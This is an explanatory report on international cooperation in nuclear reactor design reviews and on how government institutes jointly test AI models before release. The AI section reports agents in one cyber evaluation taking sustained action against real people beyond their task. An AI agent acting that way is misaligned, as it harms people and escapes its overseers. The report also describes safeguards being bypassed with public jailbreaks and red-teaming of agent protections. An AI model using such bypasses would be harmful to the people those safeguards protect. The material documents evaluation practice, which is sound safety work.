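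Such checks reduce the savings, and the rule may also be harder to follow than it sounds. Michael Finnerty of ONR said in 2017 that each regulator must make its own decision, but that it was very positive to have the reassurance that others had approved the technology. A reviewer who feels reassured may look less closely. ONR has enough specialists to guard against this. A small regulator would gain more from relying on others but would be less likely to notice their mistakes.

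## The 2021 closures, the remaining programme and newer joint reviews

By 2021 MDEP's working groups on the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 were running out of reactors to review. Both EPRs at Taishan and all four AP1000s in China were in commercial operation, and the NRC had finished certifying the APR1400. The Policy Group closed the three groups at the end of that year and reorganised the rest of the programme around the Russian VVER and the Chinese HPR1000. Most Western regulators now conduct joint reviews of new reactors outside MDEP, usually in smaller groups.

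### Why three groups closed

In September 2019 the Policy Group decided to end MDEP in its existing form by 2022. It expected the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400 groups to finish their programme plans by then, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *2019-2021 MDEP Annual Report* (2023). In October 2020 the Policy Group approved closing the three groups by the end of 2021. At the same meeting it set the two-year limit on operating experience. Taishan 1 had passed that limit by the time the EPR group discussed the reactor's damaged fuel.

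The members had discussed that limit for years. MDEP existed to review designs, but a regulator still licensing a reactor could learn a lot from one already overseeing a reactor in operation. Two years was a compromise, because problems in that period often come from the design or commissioning. The limit left little for a group to do once its members' reactors were in service. By 2020 the three groups were mostly collecting lessons from commissioning and early operation.

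The closures came at an awkward time for some plants. At the end of 2021 Olkiluoto 3 had just started its first chain reaction, Flamanville 3 was three years from joining the grid, and Vogtle 3 had not loaded fuel. MDEP's remit would have covered start-up problems at all three. The AP1000 group had passed lessons from China to Vogtle, but it had closed by the time Vogtle had lessons to pass to India, the group's newest member.

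The EPR regulators wanted to continue and had already listed further work on operating reactors. They took this work to the NEA's Committee on Nuclear Regulatory Activities, which had already taken in several of MDEP's groups.

| Group | Left MDEP | What happened to its work |
|---|---|---|
| Digital control systems | 2017–18 | Moved to the committee |
| Engineering codes | 2017–18 | Moved to the committee |
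| ABWR | 2018 | Moved to the committee |
| Factory inspections | End of 2021 | Moved to the committee, and since 2023 part of its Working Group on Supply Chain |
| EPR | End of 2021 | Moved to the committee, and now part of its Working Group on Reactor Oversight |
| AP1000 | End of 2021 | Ended with a closure report |
| APR1400 | End of 2021 | Ended with a final report |
| VVER and HPR1000 | Still in MDEP | Continue under a new Management Board |

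In December 2021 the EPR regulators proposed to join the committee's group on operating experience. The committee was about to replace its whole structure, and in 2023 the regulators were still looking into joining as an "exchange forum", according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *2021-2023 MDEP Annual Report* (2026). The same report places their work in the new Working Group on Reactor Oversight. The factory inspectors spent 2022 as a semi-independent part of another group before the committee merged them into its group on supply chains.

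The committee is well suited to subjects that concern every regulator, such as counterfeit parts, but less obviously suited to a single reactor design. Its Working Group on Policy and Licensing deals with general procedures and guidance, and leaves design-specific questions to MDEP to avoid duplicating work. MDEP no longer has groups on the EPR, AP1000 and APR1400, so nobody is clearly responsible for design questions about those three reactors, although the EPR regulators do have a forum for operating experience.

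### A smaller programme under a Management Board

The new framework was for the regulators in the two groups that would continue. Eight of them held a special session in March 2021: Argentina, China, Finland, Hungary, Russia, South Africa, Türkiye and the UK. They agreed to complete the transition first and consider new members and technologies later. They also wanted the working groups to put more effort into harmonising regulatory practice, which had progressed slowly in the first fifteen years.

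Western regulators were prominent in this work. Mark Foy of ONR chaired the Policy Group during the transition, and Tapani Virolainen of STUK led the team that rewrote the terms of reference. The team met three times in 2021. It kept the membership criteria. A member's country must be committed to building new reactors or have firm plans to do so, and new members must share information and help pay for the programme. MDEP would start the new period without any groups on general subjects but could set them up later.

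The main change in governance was that a single Management Board replaced both the Policy Group and the Steering Technical Committee. That made sense for a programme with two designs, although one body now approves both technical papers and budgets. The Board elected its officers at its first meeting in January 2022, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme charts way forward*. It unanimously chose Alexey Ferapontov, deputy chairman of the Russian regulator, Rostechnadzor, as chair.

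Two of the eight regulators left in 2022, Finland on 15 June and Britain at the end of the year. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *2024-2025 MDEP Annual Report* (2026) lists the remaining members as Argentina, China, Hungary, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. The IAEA still takes part.

Brazil and India, which were not members in mid-2025, may since have become full members. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP)*, a web page last reviewed on 5 March 2026, lists Brazil in a new group on small reactors and India in the VVER group, but still gives the number of participating countries as six. On 19 September 2025 the Board elected Anıl Bölme of the Turkish regulator as chair, and Ferapontov became vice-chair.

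The programme's public reporting has also slowed. The reports on 2021–23, 2023–24 and 2024–25 all carry a 2026 copyright date, so outsiders may have waited more than two years for the first. Ferapontov wrote in the latest report that the 2022 reform was meant to improve transparency, among other things.

### Russia's suspension and the missing regulators

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, about a month after Ferapontov's election. On 8 March the OECD (2022) announced that its Council had immediately suspended Russia and Belarus from taking part in OECD bodies. The NEA suspended Russia's membership on 11 April, effective 11 May, according to Interfax's *Russia's membership in OECD Nuclear Energy Agency suspended* (2022).

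Rostechnadzor nevertheless kept its place in MDEP, and its deputy chairman ran the Management Board for more than three years while the NEA served as secretariat. The latest annual report lists Russia as one of MDEP's six members, but its page about the NEA marks Russia as suspended. The report doesn't explain the difference. MDEP has its own terms of reference, members and annual fee, so membership probably doesn't depend on belonging to the NEA. China and South Africa are full members of MDEP but have never belonged to the NEA.

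It would be easy to conclude that Western regulators left because of the war, but the documented reasons are different:

- **France, the United States, Canada, Japan, Korea and the UAE** were not in the VVER or HPR1000 groups, for which the new framework was designed. The Policy Group took the decisions that produced this result in 2019 and 2020, well before the invasion.
- **Sweden** had already withdrawn in 2019.
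- **Finland** left because of the cancellation of Hanhikivi 1, a VVER that a Rosatom subsidiary was to build. The Finnish company Fennovoima ended the contract in May 2022. It blamed delays and the supplier's inability to deliver, and added that the war had made the project riskier. The war therefore played some part in the Finnish decision, but through the reactor project.
- **The UK** left because of the cancellation of its HPR1000 construction project.

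These reasons follow from MDEP's old rule that a regulator joins a group because it has a reactor to review. Hungary, which belongs to both the EU and the NEA, fits the rule too. It has stayed because it is building a VVER at Paks.

The rule doesn't explain why no Western regulator has joined the newer group on small reactors, since Britain, Canada, France and the United States all have small-reactor projects. The NEA's reports give no reason. They do show that contact continued for a time after the invasion. Participants from Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Korea, Britain and the United States attended MDEP's conference at Antalya in April 2023. In his foreword to the report on that period, Ferapontov didn't mention the war but wrote that there "should not be any national boundaries" for nuclear safety or for cooperation on it.

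### Two old groups: an exporter and its customers

The VVER group is now the most active. China, Hungary, Russia and Türkiye all have VVER reactors under construction or in operation, so their specialists have current files to compare. Between 2021 and 2023 the group published a common position on the reliability of the reactor pressure vessel. It also completed technical reports on differences between VVER-1000 plants and on how regulators treat uncertainty in accident calculations.

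The Board provisionally approved two further reports in December 2024. One collects lessons from reviewing preliminary safety reports, which applicants submit before construction. The other covers how to remove heat from the containment over a long period after a core has melted. About 100 people from regulators and companies discussed similar subjects, including changes from the reference design, at a workshop in Budapest in April 2025.

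The VVER group was drafting a common position on the Vienna Declaration by mid-2021 and was still finalising the text four years later. The declaration is a 2015 statement by the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Its first principle is that new plants should be designed, sited and built to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early or large releases of radioactive material. The EPR group published its position on this in 2018. The VVER group may have taken longer because it could resume its draft only after the Finnish and Hungarian regulators had received their licensing documents.

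The HPR1000 group has had more trouble. In the early years its members discussed ONR's formal observations from its generic assessment of the British version, along with the company's plans for dealing with them. The same kind of exchange had been useful in the EPR group, where regulators learned of each other's questions while their own reviews were open. After ONR left, the group consisted of the Chinese regulator, NNSA, and the regulators of Argentina and South Africa, neither of which had an HPR1000 under construction. Argentina's state nuclear company had signed a construction contract in February 2022, and its regulator had drawn up extra requirements for the reactor. South Africa had not chosen a design by mid-2023.

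In June 2025 China had five HPR1000s in operation and 17 under construction. The NNSA therefore had plenty of experience to share, but no other member of the group had a construction site where it could use that experience. The group published two common positions and a technical report in 2021–23, on subjects such as keeping a melted core inside the reactor vessel, and finalised a third position, on the Vienna Declaration. It completed no new position or report in the next two years. It postponed its first workshop with industry from 2024 to 2025–26. In September 2024 the Management Board asked the group to review its achievements and look for a new direction.

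Both groups contain the regulator of the country that sells the reactor and regulators of countries that have bought or might buy it. This was partly true of the earlier groups, but the EPR group also had several strong regulators that had developed independently of the vendor's home authority and were prepared to contradict the vendor in public. A regulator in Ankara or Pretoria can learn a great deal from its counterparts in Moscow or Beijing, but it now has fewer colleagues to ask for an independent view of the same design than it had in 2021.

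### Two new groups: gas-cooled and small reactors

Participants at the Antalya conference recommended that MDEP look at newer technologies, and in September 2023 the Management Board agreed to prepare two groups. One covers high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, which use gas instead of water to carry heat from the core. The other covers small and medium-sized light-water reactors on land, many of them modular designs whose makers want to build large parts in a factory.

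Each began with an open workshop. About 300 people from 29 countries registered for an online meeting on gas-cooled reactors in March 2024. About 80 people from 23 countries took part in a meeting on small reactors in Ankara that June, half of them online. Argentina, China, Russia and South Africa then formed the group on gas-cooled reactors, and Argentina, China, Russia and Türkiye formed the one on small reactors. The workshops have brought in few new regulators so far, apart from Brazil if the NEA's web page is right.

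The gas-cooled group held its first meeting in November 2024, with representatives from the IAEA and the Generation IV International Forum attending. China described a reactor that it already operates, while Russia and South Africa presented design projects. The members chose three subjects: the Vienna Declaration, the selection of materials, and fuel qualification, which means showing that the fuel will hold its radioactive contents in normal use and in accidents. Fuel was an obvious choice because much of the safety case for these reactors depends on the coatings of their small fuel particles staying intact.

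The small-reactor group met in Paris the same month and in Ankara in May 2025. It has begun two technical reports. One is about the source term, the amount and type of radioactive material that a reactor is assumed to release in an accident. A small core contains less radioactive material, so designers often argue that emergency planning zones could be smaller too. The other report will cover the criteria regulators use to judge probabilistic safety assessments, which the EPR specialists found hard to compare between countries.

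The old EPR group had one reactor in four or five versions, so its members could ask why the Finnish plant isolated a broken tube faster than the French one. The new groups each cover a whole type of reactor, and their members have different designs at different stages. They can compare methods and requirements but can seldom check each other's findings on a particular valve or pipe. The organisation chart in the NEA's annual report lists them as "issue-specific" groups, which describes their work better than the web page's term, "design-specific".

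MDEP is also planning an International Safety Assessment School. In 2023 the Board supported a proposal to base it at Khalifa University in the UAE, and by 2025 the NEA reported discussions with "various universities". A school would suit the present membership, which includes countries building or planning their first large reactor of a new type. It would also partly address Jaczko's old worry that newcomers would adopt foreign reviews without learning to do their own.

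### Where Western regulators now review together

Since 2019 the American, British, Canadian and European regulators have set up joint work that is narrower than MDEP and mostly starts earlier in a reactor's life.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they do together | What each still does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reviews of advanced reactors, from 2019 | Canada and the US, with the UK from 2024 | Examine selected papers from a vendor and write joint reports | The full licensing review and the decision |
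| Joint early review of NUWARD, from 2022 | France, Finland and the Czech Republic, later also the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden | Discuss the main safety choices with the designer before it applies for a licence | Any later licensing review |
| Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, from 2022 | Regulators and companies from IAEA member states | Write procedures for sharing information and reviews | All reviews |
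| Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, from 2025 | The UK and the US | Use each other's completed assessments | The final judgement and the licence |

In August 2019 the NRC and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) signed a memorandum on advanced and small reactors. They began with limited technical questions. A joint report in 2021 covered the construction code that the American company X-energy proposed for the pressure vessel of its gas-cooled reactor. Another in 2022 examined how Terrestrial Energy, which was developing a molten salt reactor, drew up its list of events that could start an accident. The regulators told each vendor, before it had committed to a detailed design, whether the same approach would be likely to satisfy both of them. They did not approve either reactor.

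In 2022 the Canadian and US nuclear regulators agreed to work together on the BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor of about 300 megawatts from GE Hitachi. Ontario Power Generation planned to build it at Darlington in Canada, and the Tennessee Valley Authority was considering it for Clinch River in Tennessee. The design suited joint review because its customers wanted the same reactor, and in 2023 the two electricity companies, a Polish company and the vendor agreed to pay jointly for a standard design. Nobody had done this for the EPR, whose control system differed in nearly every country.

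ONR joined the American and Canadian regulators in a three-way memorandum in March 2024, two months after it began its own generic assessment of the BWRX-300. Like the regulators who joined MDEP's groups late, it can read the others' conclusions and still ask its own questions while the design can change.

The two regulators still make their licensing decisions separately. The CNSC licensed the construction of one BWRX-300 at Darlington in April 2025, after its own public hearings. The Tennessee Valley Authority applied to the NRC for a construction permit the following month, and the NRC began its own review under American law. The arrangement formally goes no further than MDEP did, but it probably saves more work, because specialists from the two agencies examine the same vendor document at the same time and write one report on it. In MDEP, regulators usually compared reviews they had already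 carried out separately.

**The European review of NUWARD.** NUWARD was EDF's design for a plant of about 340 megawatts with two small pressurised water reactors in one building. In June 2022 the French, Finnish and Czech regulators started a joint early review of it. They chose six subjects:

1. the general safety objectives
2. the list of accidents that the design had to withstand
3. the passive cooling system
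4. the plan for developing computer codes
5. the use of one building for two reactors
6. the approach to probabilistic assessment

The first phase ended in 2023, and Dutch, Polish and Swedish regulators joined for the second.

Since no licence application was open, the regulators could disagree without delaying anyone, and EDF could change the design cheaply. In MDEP's EPR group, by contrast, Finland was already building the plant when the British regulator raised its objections to the control system. However, a design reviewed this early may later be dropped. In mid-2024 EDF replaced the original NUWARD concept with one based on more proven technology. The regulators' conclusions on the old cooling system lost much of their direct use, although what they learned about one another's requirements still applies. None of the six regulators relied on another's assessment, because none had a finished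 one to share.

The IAEA launched its Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative in 2022, with one track for regulators and another for industry. The regulators' track had three working groups, which dealt with sharing information, joint reviews before licensing, and ways for one regulator to use another's finished review. MDEP's members always left the last of these to national practice. A common procedure could help a small regulator that wants to rely on foreign reviews but has no model for doing so safely.

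So far the initiative has mainly produced methods rather than reviews of actual reactors. It is open to many more countries than the Western arrangements, so it is one of the few places where regulators from both groups can still discuss joint reviews. MDEP's Management Board says it keeps in close contact with the initiative.

In September 2025 the British and American governments announced the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy. If a reactor has passed a safety assessment in one country, the regulator in the other may use that work to support its own assessment. The governments expected this to cut the time to license a project from three or four years to about two.

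The British and American plan would have regulators rely on each other's work more than anything MDEP agreed as a programme. MDEP's members could read one another's findings, and the NRC accepted Chinese test results for Vogtle, but the programme never aimed to let one regulator's completed assessment replace part of another's. The closest precedent is the UAE's use of Korea's safety evaluation, which the two regulators arranged between themselves. Each regulator must still reach its own decision under the British and American plan, so it stops short of the mutual acceptance that the industry has wanted since 2007.

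Whether the plan works will depend on details the announcement left open. FANR, the Emirati regulator, used a Korean conclusion only if it met four conditions. The British and American governments published a target time but no such conditions. A target makes it tempting to accept a foreign conclusion without following the reasoning behind it, which took FANR's reviewers a lot of work.

Much of the shared review work will probably go from the NRC to ONR at first, because several of the small reactors that companies have proposed for Britain are American, including X-energy's, which Centrica hopes to build at Hartlepool. Rolls-Royce's small reactor, which ONR has been assessing since 2022, could test the arrangement in the other direction. British law will still require a licensee to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so ONR may accept an American calculation and, as it did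 with the AP1000's fuel pool, still ask for a different design.

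## How government institutes test AI models together

Britain and the United States announced the first government institutes for testing AI models in November 2023, and within a year the two institutes had tested models together. Most joint tests since then have used models that anyone can download. The most capable models belong to a few American companies, and an institute usually gets access to one before release only if the developer agrees. Since September 2026, access has also seemed to depend on the White House.

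### What an institute tests for

The British institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It has roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It described its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during its first year:

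- misuse, mainly whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks
- effects on people and society, such as manipulating what users believe
- autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long series of actions in ways that might limit human oversight
- safeguards, meaning how easily someone can get round the developer's protections

The cheapest method is a set of questions that software marks automatically. In agent tests, the model gets tools and has to complete a task, such as finding a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Experts also try to get dangerous help from the model. The slowest method compares how well people do a task with the model to how well people do it with existing tools, such as internet search.

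AISI planned to use these methods in three tiers, moving to the next tier if a result was worrying. The automated tests in the first tier take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The second tier adds manual work and takes another one to two weeks, and the third takes several weeks.

Developers don't always allow that much time. AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. By AISI's earlier estimate, that was hardly enough for the first tier, including its checks and report, though its tools may be faster now.

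Access also varies in depth. With "black-box" access, testers can only send the model prompts and read its output. "Grey-box" access shows them some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access gives them the whole model, which they can also train further. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access also gives testers information that could help a competitor or an attacker if it leaked, but Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries can keep this risk low.

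Even a thorough test gives little evidence of how a model will behave in other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said it was "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the settings tested, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). AISI itself thought the science was too new for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

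Testing can also do harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. A developer would have good reason to ask about this before sharing an unreleased model with the institute.

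### The joint American and British tests of 2024

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI safety testing in April 2024. That August the American institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI before their release, and published the results in November and December respectively.

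Each institute ran its own tests on biology, cyberattacks and software development, and compared the new model with older ones. They also tested the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got past them in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's protections). The o1 model performed much like the older models, except that it solved some cryptography problems that the older models could not. In both reports, the institutes warned that their time and resources had been limited.

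The American and British institutes don't seem to have published another joint pre-deployment evaluation since. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how both institutes had attacked their safeguards. The American team found security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while the British team looked for ways round its protections against biological misuse. The work was useful to OpenAI, but was closer to two separate tests than a joint one.

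AISI still named its American counterpart as a partner on 12 October 2026, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*. That counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and recently took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, wrote that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more attention and money. According to the same article, carried in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's.

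### The international network and its first test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK is its coordinator for 2026. China, which has several leading AI developers, is not a member.

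| Joint test | Institutes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) |
| Pre-deployment evaluations, published November and December 2024 | US and UK | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (unreleased when testing began) |
| Languages and cyberattacks, published February 2025 | Led by Singapore, Japan and the UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (open-weight) |
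| Agents, published July 2025 | Led by Singapore and the UK | A mix of open-weight and closed models |

The pilot used Meta's Llama 3.1, a convenient choice because it is an open-weight model: Meta publishes the numbers that make it up, so any institute can run it without asking permission. The three teams used public tests that were already too easy for leading models, because they wanted to compare their methods, not learn anything new about the model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) sets out the results.

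One test consisted of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but it scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's run, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in the US run. The teams exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2 percent. The full test has about 1,300 questions, so if Singapore used all of them, roughly 80 answers went from wrong to right with no change in the model.

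Another test asked questions about a passage of text, some of which had no answer. The teams reported an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a question that has an answer, precision is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave. The American team scored 82.7, Singapore's 77.5 and Britain's 73.3. This time the gap was not due to a bug. The Americans had spent longer on their instructions to the model and asked it to reason before answering, while the other teams had used basic instructions.

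The second result is more troubling for safety tests, because two institutes could examine the same model competently and disagree about how capable it is. The one that made less effort would rate the model as less dangerous. The network suggested reporting scores over a range of prompting strategies instead of a single figure.

### Ten languages, then agents

The next exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The members translated questions from existing tests into ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, and produced 6,000 new prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

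Singapore ran the prompts through both models in all ten languages, and another AI model graded the answers. Each participating country then had people check the grades in the languages they knew. The automatic grades were fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers disagreed with them in several, especially Telugu and Farsi, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). An institute with no Telugu speakers could easily have reported that the safeguards worked. No single country has reviewers for every language, which is probably the best argument for the network.

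The evidence is limited because the reported results come from one run per language and because some languages had few reviewers. Even people working in the same language sometimes judged an answer differently, so the members wanted more detailed grading rules.

For the cyber tests, Britain ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of tasks, and on a set that France had developed for its own use. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on their prompts beforehand, which they found saved time in reviewing the results. They warned against using the scores to judge whether either model was safe to release.

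The third exercise, in 2025, dealt with agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The US was not on the list of participants. The members again cared more about method than scores. Agents are harder to test because they can reach a correct result through a bad process. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which testers would miss if they checked only the booking.

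### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published a list of eight points of agreement, which AISI summarised in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

1. decide what a test is for before designing it
2. explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
3. choose settings to match the purpose, either the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use
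4. check quality, for example by reading transcripts
5. report each evaluation separately
6. make the main findings clear to non-specialists
7. give estimates of uncertainty and make tests realistic
8. consider other languages and cultures

These are sensible but general, and several follow directly from the joint tests. None of them includes a score above which a model would be considered dangerous. The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. By the time they met in Seoul in July, three of the institutes had published papers on those questions.

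| Open question | What a member has proposed |
|---|---|
| Should a test start from a theory of how the ability could lead to real harm? | No paper announced in Seoul |
| What should evaluators do first when time and money are short? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, and begin with light tests |
| What should evaluators publish? | Canada: be open about aims and methods, but withhold dangerous details |
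| How flexible should report templates be? | No paper announced in Seoul |
| How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not only models? | Singapore: build realistic test environments and look at how the system reached its result |

The network also finished its first best-practice document in time for the Seoul meeting, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document gives outside evaluators more detail on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. The next round of guidance is to focus particularly on agents.

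### What governments share and what they keep back

In the pilot, the institutes could share nearly everything, including code and transcripts, because both the model and the tests were public. France went further and let Britain run its internal cyber tests. The members haven't published a similar account of what they exchange about unreleased models.

There are good reasons to keep some test material secret. Canada's institute would hold back test questions on weapons and cyberattacks, along with new jailbreaks, because they could help an attacker. Published questions may also end up in a model's training data, which lets the model score well without having the ability being tested. For this reason, Scale AI, an American company, and CAISSI have built a 600-question chemistry test and kept its data from developers (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).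 Each additional government that receives such a test is another place it could leak from.

Governments also sometimes decline to say which models they are testing. In January 2026, a British MP asked whether AISI had received models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

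In October Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. They intend to pass sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, used by their intelligence alliance with the US, Australia and New Zealand. They will also explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026).

### Consent and law

British access to unreleased models rests on voluntary agreements. One of them, a memorandum with Google DeepMind, commits the company to deeper work with AISI (UK government, *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*). AISI has said it isn't trying to impose requirements on developers.

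The American system is voluntary too. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 disclaims any power to require a licence or permit for an AI model, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses* (2026). It sets up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities, and the White House finished the framework by August (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). If a model meets a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release it to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this because nobody outside can catch a mistake. The secrecy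 also makes cooperation harder, since a foreign institute can't compare its results with the threshold unless the US shares it.

The European Union relies on law. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if a company's documents are not enough to show compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the company's interface or other technical means. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

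This is much stronger than a memorandum, but it is aimed at companies that place models on the European market, so a company can probably keep a model from the Commission by not releasing it there. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access before release, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice.

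### The dispute of autumn 2026

AISI did not test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given access to any organisation outside the US. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

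Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). That reason makes sense for models that are good at hacking. But if the policy applies to every frontier model, AISI will have to wait for the Americans to finish their tests, and may get little time for its own before release.

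On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models". He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He said the government had spent weeks working with the US and the companies to keep its access (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

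## Which parts of the reactor programme could serve AI testing

Nobody seems to have proposed MDEP by name as a model for testing AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear world, and its discussion of them never mentions the programme. The comparison below is therefore based on the programme's record, not on a published proposal.

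Many of the works in Hatz's review draw on arms control or the IAEA. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests an International AI Agency that would grow out of the network of institutes and check whether countries control their developers. Countries without an approved system could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier AI needs huge, visible data centres and only five to ten companies matter. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

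Critics answer that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single kind of weapon. It is software, which is hard to detect, and private companies lead its development. Governments also don't agree on how dangerous AI is, whereas they did agree about the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because we can learn from finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

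Some of these criticisms matter less for MDEP than for the IAEA. An arms inspector has to find what a country is hiding, but a reactor vendor brings its design to the regulator and asks for approval. MDEP's members only needed to be reviewing the same product, which is quite likely for AI given the small number of companies Belfield describes. The speed of AI development and the independence of the companies are more serious problems.

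### Separate decisions, where there is a decision

MDEP took no legal power from its members, which is probably why ten governments accepted it so easily. AI institutes could cooperate on the same terms. But reactor vendors answered regulators' questions because the regulators could refuse them a licence, and most AI developers don't need one.

Britain's voluntary access agreements cover OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. In November 2026 six countries and ten AI companies backed a declaration that went a little further. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta did not sign. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable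 or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text is weak on enforcement.

In a voluntary programme, a developer that expected bad results could stay out, or leave one country out, as Anthropic did with Britain in September 2026. MDEP did not have this weakness, because a vendor that avoided the NRC could not sell a reactor in America.

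Even without a licensing law, developers have a practical reason to prefer a joint review. Outside testing takes up staff time, because employees have to set up access and answer questions, and Charnock and colleagues name this as one of the two main obstacles to giving testers more access. Answering one list of questions from three institutes is less work than answering three separate lists. Governments also need no licensing law to refuse to use a model in their own ministries, or to warn banks and power companies about what it can do.

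That reply works for developers that already cooperate. For the others, some government would need a power like the one Belfield describes, which would let regulators hold back a high-risk model until independent tests satisfied them. The European Commission has part of such a power. If one or two members of a joint programme could restrict a model, developers would also take the other institutes' findings more seriously, knowing that those members could act on them.

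### A group for each developer

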